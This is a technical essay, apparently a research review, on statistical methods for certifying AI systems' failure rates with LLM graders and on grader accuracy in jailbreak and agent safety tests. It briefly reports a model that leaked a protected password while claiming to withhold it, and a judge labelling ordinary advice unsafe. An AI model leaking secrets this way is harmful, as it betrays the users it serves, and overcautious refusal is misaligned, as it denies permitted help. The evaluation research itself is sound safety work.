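Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. The grader raises about 20 false alarms on 1,000 safe cases, with a standard error of 4.4, so the standard error of the false positive rate is about 0.44 percentage points. The grader would flag outputs from a system at the failure limit only 0.88 points more often than outputs from a system that never fails. Grading more outputs barely helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the failure rate that gives an even chance of passing only from 0.12% to 0.18%. If the evaluator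 knew both of the grader's error rates exactly, it would be 0.69%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between using estimated and known error rates the "Oracle Gap".

Now suppose the evaluator ignores the grader and uses the 1,100 labels on a random sample of the system's outputs. The test can allow at most five failures, because a system at the 1% limit would have five or fewer just under 4% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of about 0.5% has an even chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.12% passes more than 99% of the time. The direct test is also easier to arrange because it doesn't need 100 known harmful cases, which are hard to find when harm is rare.

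With the same sensitivity and the same labels, the grader-based test would outperform the direct test if the grader's false positive rate were below about 0.6%. But at such low rates, the calibration set contains only a handful of false positives, and the normal approximation used to set the critical value is poor.

When failures are rarer still, direct sampling may find none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares ways of estimating such rates and reports that direct sampling, given the same number of labels as the other methods, found no failures for most targets. A count of zero can still support a certificate under the zero-miss rule, but it gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Importance sampling draws more samples where failures seem likely and then reweights the results. Some of its estimates were far too low when the search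 covered little of the relevant region, or far too high when a single rare failure dominated the total.

### Higher limits

The same grader and 1,100 labels give much better results at higher limits. The last two columns show the true failure rate at which a system has a 50% chance of passing.

| Limit | Critical share of flags | With the grader | With human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
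| 5% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 22.9% |

At the 5% limit the two methods do about equally well, and at the 25% limit the grader does slightly better. Its advantage would be larger if the calibration set suited the task. With about 460 harmful and 640 safe labels, the failure rate at which a system has an even chance of passing the 25% limit rises to 23.7%. Matching that with human labels alone would take a sample of about 3,000. The grader also helps more when labels are scarce. With 100 randomly chosen labels, a system has an even chance of passing at a failure rate of about 21% with the grader and 18% without it.

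Feng and colleagues give a general condition for the grader to beat the direct test. With $m$ human labels in total and unlimited graded outputs, it is

$$(Se+Sp-1)^2 > \frac{m}{r(1-r)}\left[\frac{r_0^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_h} + \frac{(1-r_0)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}\right]$$

The left side is 0.77 for the grader in the example. For the 1% limit and a true failure rate of 0.5%, the right side is 4.3, so the condition fails by a wide margin. For the 25% limit and a true failure rate of 23%, the right side is 0.42, so the condition holds. A safer system requires a better grader because $r(1-r)$ shrinks as the failure rate falls.

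The paper's three experiments fit this pattern. Two used small language models to classify online comments, one on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments and one on the Hate Speech Offensive dataset of tweets. A wrong classification counted as a failure, and larger language models judged whether each classification was wrong. The third used answers from Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot model, in the SafeRLHF dataset and counted unsafe answers as failures. Feng and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times with fresh samples.

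In all three, the rate of false certification stayed at about 5%. When the judge was accurate, the grader-based test certified good systems considerably more often than a test using human labels alone, but it lost that advantage when the judge was poor. In a separate simulation with 95% sensitivity, the advantage was gone at a false positive rate of 50%. On Jigsaw, combining two judges and counting an error only when both flagged one gave better results than either prompt alone.

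These results provide little evidence about rare harm. The hate speech classifier in the worked examples was wrong 41% of the time, and the main simulation used a limit of 25%. The results support using a grader to check mediocre systems against generous limits, but most safety certifiers will need to check systems that rarely fail against strict limits.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines human and grader labels without needing the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator gets human labels for a random sample of the system's outputs and measures how far the share the grader flags in that sample exceeds the share that people call harmful. Subtracting that excess from the share the grader flags in the large set gives the estimated failure rate.

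For example, a grader flags 290 of 10,000 outputs, or 2.9%. People then review a random sample of another 1,000 outputs and find 11 harmful, while the grader flags 31, so it overstates the failure rate by 2.0 percentage points. Subtracting this from 2.9% gives a corrected estimate of 0.9%.

This plain version trusts the grader too much when the grader is noisy. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the grader an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

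$$\hat r = \bar h + \lambda\,(\hat f - \hat f_{cal})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share of the random sample that people call harmful, $\hat f_{cal}$ is the share of the same sample that the grader flags, and $\hat f$ is the share it flags in the large set. If the grader flags a larger share of the large set than of the sample, the sample probably has too few harmful outputs by chance, and the formula raises the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the plain version, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. With unlimited graded outputs, this weight equals the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of passed outputs that are harmful, which is 0.31 for the example grader at a failure rate of 1%.

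*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any standard estimator that uses the same data. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same grader, assuming the evaluator has 1,100 random human labels and unlimited graded outputs. For each method, it shows how many random human labels would give an equally precise estimate without the grader.

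| True failure rate | Rogan–Gladen | Plain version | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 415 | 530 | 1,520 |
| 5% | 1,750 | 2,200 | 2,850 |
| 25% | 4,290 | 5,170 | 5,390 |

At a failure rate of 1%, using either of the first two methods is equivalent to losing at least half of the human labels. PPI++ is equivalent to having about 38% more labels, because it gives a noisy grader little weight. These figures are rough, since a sample of 1,100 would contain only about 11 harmful outputs at that rate. At a failure rate of 25%, the choice of method matters much less than the decision to use a grader.

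Chen and colleagues found larger differences in simulations with poor judges. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as calibration labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide, and the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. But an ordinary interval from 41 to 49 human votes alone would be 23 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak seem to have added nothing under any method.

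A judge was more useful in a safety example. GLIDE's *Case Study*, from the makers of a software library for these methods, applies them to R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents at work that experts have labelled safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 65.5% of the records as unsafe, while the experts flagged 52.5%. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.59. The evaluators hid all but 100 of the expert labels, then used those and the judge's verdicts to estimate the share that the experts had called unsafe. The best version of the method, which also divided the records by type of application, gave an estimate as precise, on average, as one from about 157 expert labels alone. This saving is modest, even though the judge had a lot of information. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the paper on the library, shows that the judge's prompt included each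 agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions.

### How many human labels a study needs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns the same idea into a planning formula. The grader first labels all $N$ outputs, and people then label a random subset of $n$. The evaluator predicts the missing human labels from the grader's verdicts and uses the subset to correct the predictions. The estimate stays valid even if the predictions are bad, because the evaluator sets each output's chance of getting a human label.

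Let $n^*$ be the number of human labels the study would need without a grader, and $\rho$ the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

$$n = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1/n^* - \rho^2/N}$$

If a study needs 200 human labels and $\rho^2$ is 0.7, grading 2,000 outputs reduces the number of human labels needed to 65, and grading 400 reduces it to about 93. Increasing $N$ can't reduce the number below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 in this example, and only a better grader can lower this minimum.

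For yes-or-no verdicts, $\rho^2$ follows from the error rates and the failure rate:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{r(1-r)(Se+Sp-1)^2}{f(1-f)}$$

An apparently good grader saves few human labels when harm is rare, because $\rho^2$ is then low. With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, $\rho^2$ is 0.80 at a failure rate of 25%, 0.27 at 1% and 0.04 at 0.1%. If the grader labels 10,000 outputs, a study that would need 1,100 human labels without it needs about 250 at a failure rate of 25%, about 820 at 1% and almost all 1,100 at 0.1%.

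Human labels improve the estimate more where the grader is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, half of 1,000 cases have a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and half have 0.3, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 human labels. The design that needs the fewest labels takes 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. A design that takes 150 and 45 gives the same precision but uses about twice as many labels. However, the best division usually saves little labelling compared with labelling the same share of every group. In Kim's comparisons, it saved up to 12.9% when the two values of $\rho^2$ were 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

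The formula requires a value for $\rho^2$ before the study begins, normally from a pilot. If the pilot overestimates $\rho^2$, the study will have too few human labels, so Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The pilot's failure rate also has to be realistic. A pilot with equal numbers of harmful and safe cases would give the example grader a $\rho^2$ of 0.78, nearly three times its value for a system that fails 1% of the time.

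### Lower variance or explicit error rates

Researchers disagree about which approach evaluators should prefer. Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ because it gets the most precision from the same labels. Feng and colleagues found that tests based on prediction-powered inference usually certified more good systems than their own test did, especially when the grader was poor. They still defend their method because it reports the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate, so readers can check them, see which error is weakening the test and choose a better grader. They regard prediction-powered inference as treating the grader as a black box.

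Lee and colleagues have a stronger objection: prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled cases have the same failure rate as the outputs under test. In the calibration set of 100 harmful and 1,000 safe cases, the grader flags 90 of the harmful cases and 20 of the safe ones. It flags 110 cases when 100 are harmful, so it appears to overstate the failure rate by only 0.9 percentage points. If a system truly fails 1% of the time, the same grader flags 2.9% of its outputs. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts those 0.9 points and estimates a failure rate of 2.0%, twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 1%, because it doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and safe cases in the calibration set.

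An evaluator can correct this by weighting the labelled cases, as Kim's design allows, but only if every output had a known chance of selection. The extra harmful cases can meet this condition if they come from the system's own outputs, but not if they come from an old collection or were written for the test.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity on a new system without new human labels, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. If they change, the correction can reverse the ranking of two systems, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true error rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Correcting both models' results with one set of grader error rates made Gemma's estimated error rate 33 points higher than Qwen's (95% interval 19 to 49). The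 grader was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma, with a Youden's index of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly favored Gemma but overestimated its advantage at 15 points.

Fiedler also proves that if the evaluator reuses calibration labels from another system, PPI++ stays unbiased only when its weight is one divided by Youden's index, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. Part of each method's apparent advantage therefore comes from the labels it uses. PPI++ is more precise because it has a random sample from the system under test, and Rogan–Gladen is easier to reuse because it doesn't need one.

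With such a sample, evaluators can get both precision and explicit error rates. Maximum likelihood finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the data, and Chen and colleagues show that the variance of its failure-rate estimate matches that of PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version that adds constraints to the estimate. Feng and colleagues tried a simpler form, restricting the estimated error rates to a plausible range. This made their test more powerful, particularly with fewer than 50 labels, but they warn that a wrong range can raise the risk of false certification. Because of that risk, a developer who profits from the certificate shouldn't choose the range.

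A fresh random sample from the system under test seems worth collecting for a certificate. The certifier can then base the decision on PPI++ or maximum likelihood, and publish the grader's error rates and the underlying counts with the result. If the failure-rate limit is 1% or lower and the grader's false positive rate is of similar size, the human labels will provide most of the evidence. In that case, directly counting failures and using an exact bound is simpler and avoids the normal approximation. Rogan–Gladen is still the natural choice when the only labels available come from a set with added harmful cases. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index with a confidence interval for each system, and making a weaker claim when the index is low instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

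## How often graders agree with human reviewers

Most published comparisons of graders with people report how often the two give the same label. When harm is rare, that figure is a poor guide to the grader's sensitivity. Suppose reviewers label 100 of 1,000 outputs harmful, and the grader disagrees with them on 50 of the 1,000, so agreement is 95%. If all 50 are misses, the grader's sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 100%. If all 50 are false alarms, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 94.4%.

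The grader behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with human reviewers on 89.0% of 600 responses, but it missed 23.6% of the responses they had labelled harmful, and 33% of those in biology. The 89.0% may overstate agreement if it reflects the second round of checking, in which reviewers re-examined every disagreement.

### Cohen's kappa and the base rate

Many researchers report Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Let $a$ be the observed share of cases on which grader and reviewers agree, and $a_c$ the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of labels at random. Then

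$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_c}{1 - a_c}, \qquad a_c = p f + (1-p)(1-f)$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $f$ the share of cases that the grader flags. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table follows a single grader, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, through four settings.

| Base rate | Agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
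| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.63 | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.26 | 16% |

The fall in kappa reflects a real change, since the grader's flags become less trustworthy as harm becomes rarer. But a reader who doesn't know the base rate can't distinguish, from kappa alone, a good grader tested on rare harm from a mediocre one tested on common harm.

Comparing kappas can be misleading when the share of harmful responses differs, as two studies of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, show. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters labelled responses without seeing the classifier's verdicts. On the 97 responses with stored verdicts, Llama Guard missed no harmful responses and raised five false alarms, for a kappa of 0.90. That kappa implies that roughly half of the responses were harmful, so specificity was about 90%. *What Counts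 as Attack Success?* (2026) tested the same classifier on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. It missed three of the 48 responses that people had labelled harmful and raised 20 false alarms, for a lower kappa of 0.79 but a higher specificity of 98%. With the error rates from the 97 responses, its kappa on the 1,040 would have been about 0.45.

### Recovering the error rates

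Readers can often calculate how many misses and false alarms a grader produces from its published rate of agreement with human reviewers ($a$), the share of cases the reviewers label harmful ($p$) and the share the grader flags ($f$). Misses make up $(1-a+p-f)/2$ of all cases, and false alarms make up $(1-a-p+f)/2$. If $a$ is missing, readers can use kappa instead. They can also use kappa if $f$ is missing, unless exactly half of the cases are harmful.

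*What Counts as Attack Success?* also tested a judge that scored each response from 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 3, the judge flagged 4.6% of the responses, the same share as the human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.65. Those figures imply that it missed 16 of the 48 responses the reviewers judged harmful and wrongly flagged 16 others. It therefore measured the overall failure rate exactly, but if it had been used to block harmful responses, it would have let a third of them through. When only the top score counted as harmful, the judge flagged 1.3% of the responses and kappa fell to 0.31, which means that it missed 38 of the 48.

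Kappa alone doesn't determine a grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it catches. The best of the eight evaluators in that study, a yes-or-no judge with written criteria, had a kappa of 0.81. With 48 harmful responses out of 1,040, that kappa could mean either 15 misses and no false alarms or no misses and 21 false alarms, so the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

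Published error rates can be calculated with the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared its judge with expert labels on 270 responses and reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. Those figures are the judge's 26 misses and ten false alarms, each divided by all 270 responses. The paper also reports that 94.4% of the judge's flags were correct, which implies about 194 harmful responses and 76 safe ones. The judge therefore missed 13% of the harmful responses, not the one in ten that the paper describes, and flagged 13% of the safe ones. A judge screening mostly harmless traffic would wrongly flag far more responses at a false positive rate of 13% than at 3.7%.

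### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a trained classifier with three small language models that had a short written rubric in their prompts. The 596 test responses come from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and three people had labelled each one. Gao reports precision, which is the share of flags that are right, and recall, which is another word for sensitivity. Together with the numbers of correct flags, these imply 270 harmful and 326 safe responses, from which the full results follow:

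| Grader | Precision | Harmful flagged, of 270 | Safe flagged, of 326 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 263 | 52 | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 175 | 41 | 64.8% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 47 | 3 | 17.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 16 | 2 | 5.9% | 99.4% |

The grader with the highest precision missed 83% of the harm. The smallest model agreed with human reviewers 57% of the time, while a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed 55% of the time.

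This is weak evidence that trained classifiers are better in general. HarmBench built this set of responses to validate its own classifier, so the comparison favored that classifier. Gao didn't tune the prompts and acknowledges that their wording may explain part of the low sensitivity. Gao also left larger commercial models for later work. Adding harmless text around a harmful response could reverse many of the prompted models' verdicts, Gao found.

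In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, HarmBench's classifier did much worse. It missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses (a sensitivity of 56%) and raised only six false alarms. Yet it agreed with people on 97.4% of the responses, compared with 90.1% in Gao's test, because nearly all of the responses were safe. It understated harm in this study and overstated it in Gao's. The two studies may have used different versions of the classifier, and their labellers may have applied different standards of harm. A simple search for refusal phrases caught 41 of the 48 harmful responses but raised 27 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service caught 13 and raised 45 false alarms, so it agreed with people less often than a grader that flagged nothing would have.

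Gao recommends correcting a reported failure rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision. This works reasonably well on the 596 responses, because the precision was measured on the same mix of cases. But at the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would flag 17.6% of outputs from a system that fails 2% of the time. Multiplying that by the classifier's precision of 0.835 gives 14.7%, about seven times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 2%, because it doesn't rely on a precision measured at a different base rate.

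### Ten languages

In one of the broadest comparisons so far, by Vij and colleagues, government institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A third model graded the responses, and human reviewers checked its grades. The grader and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of cases in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

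The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a professional. The grader accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, while the human reviewer thought the model had endorsed the plan by giving that detail. Other errors were more obvious. In a French example, a model keeping the password "Delta012" secret declined to reveal it, but then disclosed it by telling the user that the password was not "Delta012". The grader missed the disclosure and concluded that the password was safe.

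The headline rates may overstate disagreement about harm, because the reviewers and the grader also had to decide whether each response was a refusal. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether responses were acceptable, which doesn't fit a disagreement rate of 8.3% unless that rate includes the refusal question. Japan's team published enough detail to separate the two questions for 400 prompts per model:

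| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses people called harmful | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement about harm | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |

The grader disagreed with people about Model 2 half as often as about Model 1, but it caught a smaller share of Model 2's harm. Japan's team sees promise in the grader as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms, which makes it useful for quickly finding some definite failures. Used as a gate, it would have let through more than half of the harm. Without correction, it would have reported failure rates of 10% for Model 1 and 3% for Model 2, where people found 20% and 7.5%.

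Even these sensitivities may be too high, because Japan's annotators could see the grader's verdicts. In Korea, where the four reviewers often disagreed, the grader's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. The Korean team sees this as a possible benefit, and it may well improve the labels, but it also makes the grader's agreement with them less informative.

The grader was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In Kiswahili, it marked some safe responses as unacceptable. In Farsi, it rejected a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, though it had accepted the English version. The Farsi version had an Afghan name in place of a Western one.

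### Agents

Disagreement was more frequent in the agent exercise by Seah and colleagues, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One grader disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time on average, with rates from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The other grader averaged about 28%, with rates from 23% to 41%. Annotators could look up the graders' verdicts, so fully blind labelling might have produced even higher rates.

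A 23% disagreement rate is worse than it sounds because people failed roughly two-thirds of the agents' runs. A grader that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. If the two graders failed about as many runs as people did, their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were around 0.5 and 0.4.

These rates don't convert directly into sensitivity, because an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. For the openly malicious requests, though, a fail meant the agent had carried out at least part of the harmful task. The Japanese chapter gives pass rates for these requests, as judged by people and by one of the graders. Of 186 English runs, people didn't pass 109 and the grader didn't pass 76. The grader therefore caught at most 76 of the 109, or 70%, and that assumes it flagged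 no run wrongly. The limit would be somewhat higher if people had marked many of the 109 "not applicable" instead of failing them.

The same grader was far too strict when the request was harmless but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. People passed 25 of one agent's 38 English runs of this kind, and the grader passed 10. Averaging over all tasks partly cancels these opposite errors, so a grader could come close to the right overall pass rate while misjudging both kinds of task. To correct the overall pass rate, an evaluator would have to estimate the grader's error rates for each kind separately.

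The Telugu team suggests adding a trained classifier, Granite Guardian, which labelled 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts as harmful. In 50 of the 79 leakage tasks, however, the user's request was harmless. If the 96.5% covers all 79 tasks, the classifier also flagged nearly every harmless request, so its specificity was close to zero.

### Criteria that people and graders read differently

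Some disagreement comes from the question the judges are asked. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same responses on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response was safe, was helpful or contained warnings. About 300 of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows any number of judges.

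Pairs of judges agreed on whether an English response was safe 92% of the time for violence and crime, with an alpha of 0.60, and 74% of the time for advice, with an alpha of −0.04, which is slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly labelled it safe. A more specific prompt might have settled this disagreement about policy. Inconsistency within a single judge is harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

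The study has no human labels, so it can't show the judges' sensitivity or specificity, but their disagreements do limit how accurate they can be on average. When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Pairs disagreed on 26% of the advice responses, so the average judge must be wrong on at least 13% of them, whatever the right labels are. The same reasoning gives at least 4% for violence and crime.

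Alpha can mislead as badly as kappa when one answer dominates. When asked whether each advice response was a refusal, the model Command-A gave the same answer across languages 99.89% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.00. A single differing verdict among about 1,800 would produce exactly these figures. Vishnubhotla and colleagues rightly don't take the 99.89% as proof that the model is reliable. But the alpha of zero doesn't prove it unreliable, because the set contained almost no refusals and so couldn't test whether the model recognises them.

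People also disagree with each other. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions of empathic communication. These figures are weighted kappas, which give partial credit when two ratings are close. The paper reports that agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The model's lowest scores may partly reflect questions that experts can't answer consistently. Ratings of empathy are also weak evidence of a grader's ability to detect harm, and a weighted kappa can't be converted into sensitivity or specificity.

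Requiring a grader to agree with people only as often as people agree with each other is too lenient, although developers may argue for this standard because experts disagree. If two experts are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 90.5% of cases. A grader that agrees with the correct labels at that same rate is wrong on 9.5% of cases, almost twice as often as either expert. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* would meet the standard, since its kappa against the human labels and the kappa between the paper's two experts both work out at 0.69. Errors in the reference labels can also make a grader look worse than it is, so a fairer test would compare both the grader and an additional expert with the same panel's labels.

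### Requirements these graders would have met

The earlier certification example required a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90%. The next table applies these thresholds to the graders whose error rates can be recovered, with one-sided 95% lower bounds in brackets. The bounds assume that the human labels are right and that the cases are independent.

| Grader and study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Requirement met |
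|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Gao | 97% (95%) | 84% (80%) | Sensitivity only |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Gao | 65% (60%) | 87% (84%) | Neither |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gao | 17% (14%) | 99% (98%) | Specificity only |
| Llama Guard 3, *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 94% (85%) | 98% (97%) | Both |
| Refusal phrases, *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 85% (74%) | 97% (96%) | Specificity only |
| HarmBench classifier, *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 56% (43%) | 99% (99%) | Specificity only |
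| OpenAI moderation, *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 27% (17%) | 95% (94%) | Specificity only |
| Llama Guard 3, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 100% (93%) | About 90% (78–83%) | Sensitivity only |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% (82%) | 87% (79%) | Sensitivity only |
| Grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* | 76% (about 71%) | Above 95% (above 90%) | Specificity only |
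| Judge on Japanese responses, Vij and colleagues | 47% (39%) | 100% (over 99%) | Specificity only |

Llama Guard's one pass isn't conclusive, because *What Counts as Attack Success?* tested eight graders. A grader with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would catch at least 45 of 48 harmful responses 0.8% of the time. That probability is low enough to be convincing for a grader chosen in advance, but if the best of the eight was chosen afterwards, the Bonferroni correction requires a probability below about 0.6%.

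A grader that fails this requirement can still be useful. With the error rates that Gao measured and a base rate of 1%, the HarmBench classifier would be better than passing or blocking everything if a miss were between 16 and 3,200 times as bad as a false alarm. The graders that miss most of the harm are a greater worry, because they make the tested systems look safer than they are.

Most of these graders are small or old by late-2026 standards. The GLIDE case study of agent records, described earlier, used a somewhat newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. From the study's figures, its sensitivity and specificity work out to 92% (lower bound 89%) and only 64%, respectively. Claude would easily meet the sensitivity requirement but fall far short of the one for specificity.

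Comparable figures for graders built on models released since the summer of 2026 are hard to find. Those models would probably detect a reply that leaks a password while promising to keep it secret. Greater capability is less likely to settle whether an answer that begins with a warning is harmful, because that depends on the policy and how clearly it is written.

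## Whether tested accuracy carries over to deployment

A lower confidence bound allows for chance, but only among cases like those in the test set. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the tested cases and those in real use. How far a certificate still applies after a shift depends on what has changed.

Sometimes only the base rate changes. A new version of a chatbot might give harmful answers half as often, but of the same kinds as before. The mix of case types can also change, for instance when a chatbot that used to answer short questions starts writing long stories. The definition of "harmful" can change too, usually because the company has rewritten its policy.

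| What changes | Still valid | No longer valid |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Sensitivity and specificity | Predictive values, share flagged, agreement, kappa |
| The mix of case types | Sensitivity and specificity within each type | Overall sensitivity and specificity |
| The meaning of "harmful" | The verdicts themselves | Every measure of accuracy |

As the first section showed, a different base rate changes the predictive values but not sensitivity or specificity. This holds if the grader's behaviour depends only on whether the output is harmful. Correction formulas with constant error rates rely on the same assumption. Lee and colleagues note that an output's length or style may also affect the grader's behaviour.

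If the mix of case types moves, the grader can behave exactly as before on each type and still miss far more harm. In this invented example, the shares refer to harmful cases only:

| Type of harmful case | Sensitivity | Share in the test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous instructions | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Bad advice in a calm tone | 70% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmful steps in an agent's log | 60% | 5% | 30% |

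Overall sensitivity is the average of the three sensitivities, weighted by the shares $w_k$:

$$Se = \sum_k w_k\, Se_k$$

This gives a sensitivity of 89.5% in the test and 77% in deployment. The grader misses 230 of every 1,000 harmful outputs in deployment, compared with 105 in the test. It met a requirement of 80% in the test but falls short in deployment, even though the grader has not changed. Specificity changes in the same way when the mix of safe cases changes.

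A change in the definition of "harmful" can lower a grader's accuracy even if the outputs stay the same. Suppose a grader flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs and 18 of 900 safe ones. The company then bars its chatbot from recommending specific doses, which makes 50 of the safe outputs harmful. The grader had flagged three of those 50, so it has now caught 93 of 150 harmful outputs, and its sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 62%. Reweighting the old results can't correct this because some of the labels are wrong under the new policy, so reviewers have to label the affected cases again.

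### Base rates and case types usually move together

A diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the prevalence of the disease, though doctors often treat them as fixed. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared high-prevalence with low-prevalence studies within each of 552 meta-analyses, which covered 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy one were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter.

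With those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence, so its false positive rate would nearly double, from 10% to 19%. Murad and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, in which specificity again tended to fall as prevalence rose but sensitivity followed no clear pattern. Some of the changes reached 40 percentage points.

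These differences probably arise because the mix of patients changes along with prevalence, not from prevalence itself. A specialist clinic sees both more disease and more advanced disease than a family doctor, and advanced disease is easier to detect. Its patients without the disease are harder to clear because most were referred for symptoms. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on patients with a suspected disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it to screen the general population.

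The same reasoning applies to harm, which also comes in degrees. Suppose the harmfulness of a system's outputs follows a bell curve, and the policy counts everything above a cutoff as harmful. The grader uses the same cutoff, but its estimate of each output's harmfulness has a random error with half the spread of the curve. The three systems below differ only in how far the center of the curve is from the cutoff.

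| Share of outputs truly harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 77% | 95% |
| 1% | 71% | 99% |

If harmfulness follows a bell curve, most of the safest system's harmful outputs are only slightly past the threshold for harm, where the grader makes most of its mistakes. An evaluator who tests a grader on a badly behaved model, because harmful outputs are easy to find there, may therefore overstate the grader's sensitivity on a well-behaved model. Real harm may not follow a bell curve, and a safe model might fail rarely but flagrantly. Still, it seems unwise to assume that only the base rate of harmful outputs differs between the two models.

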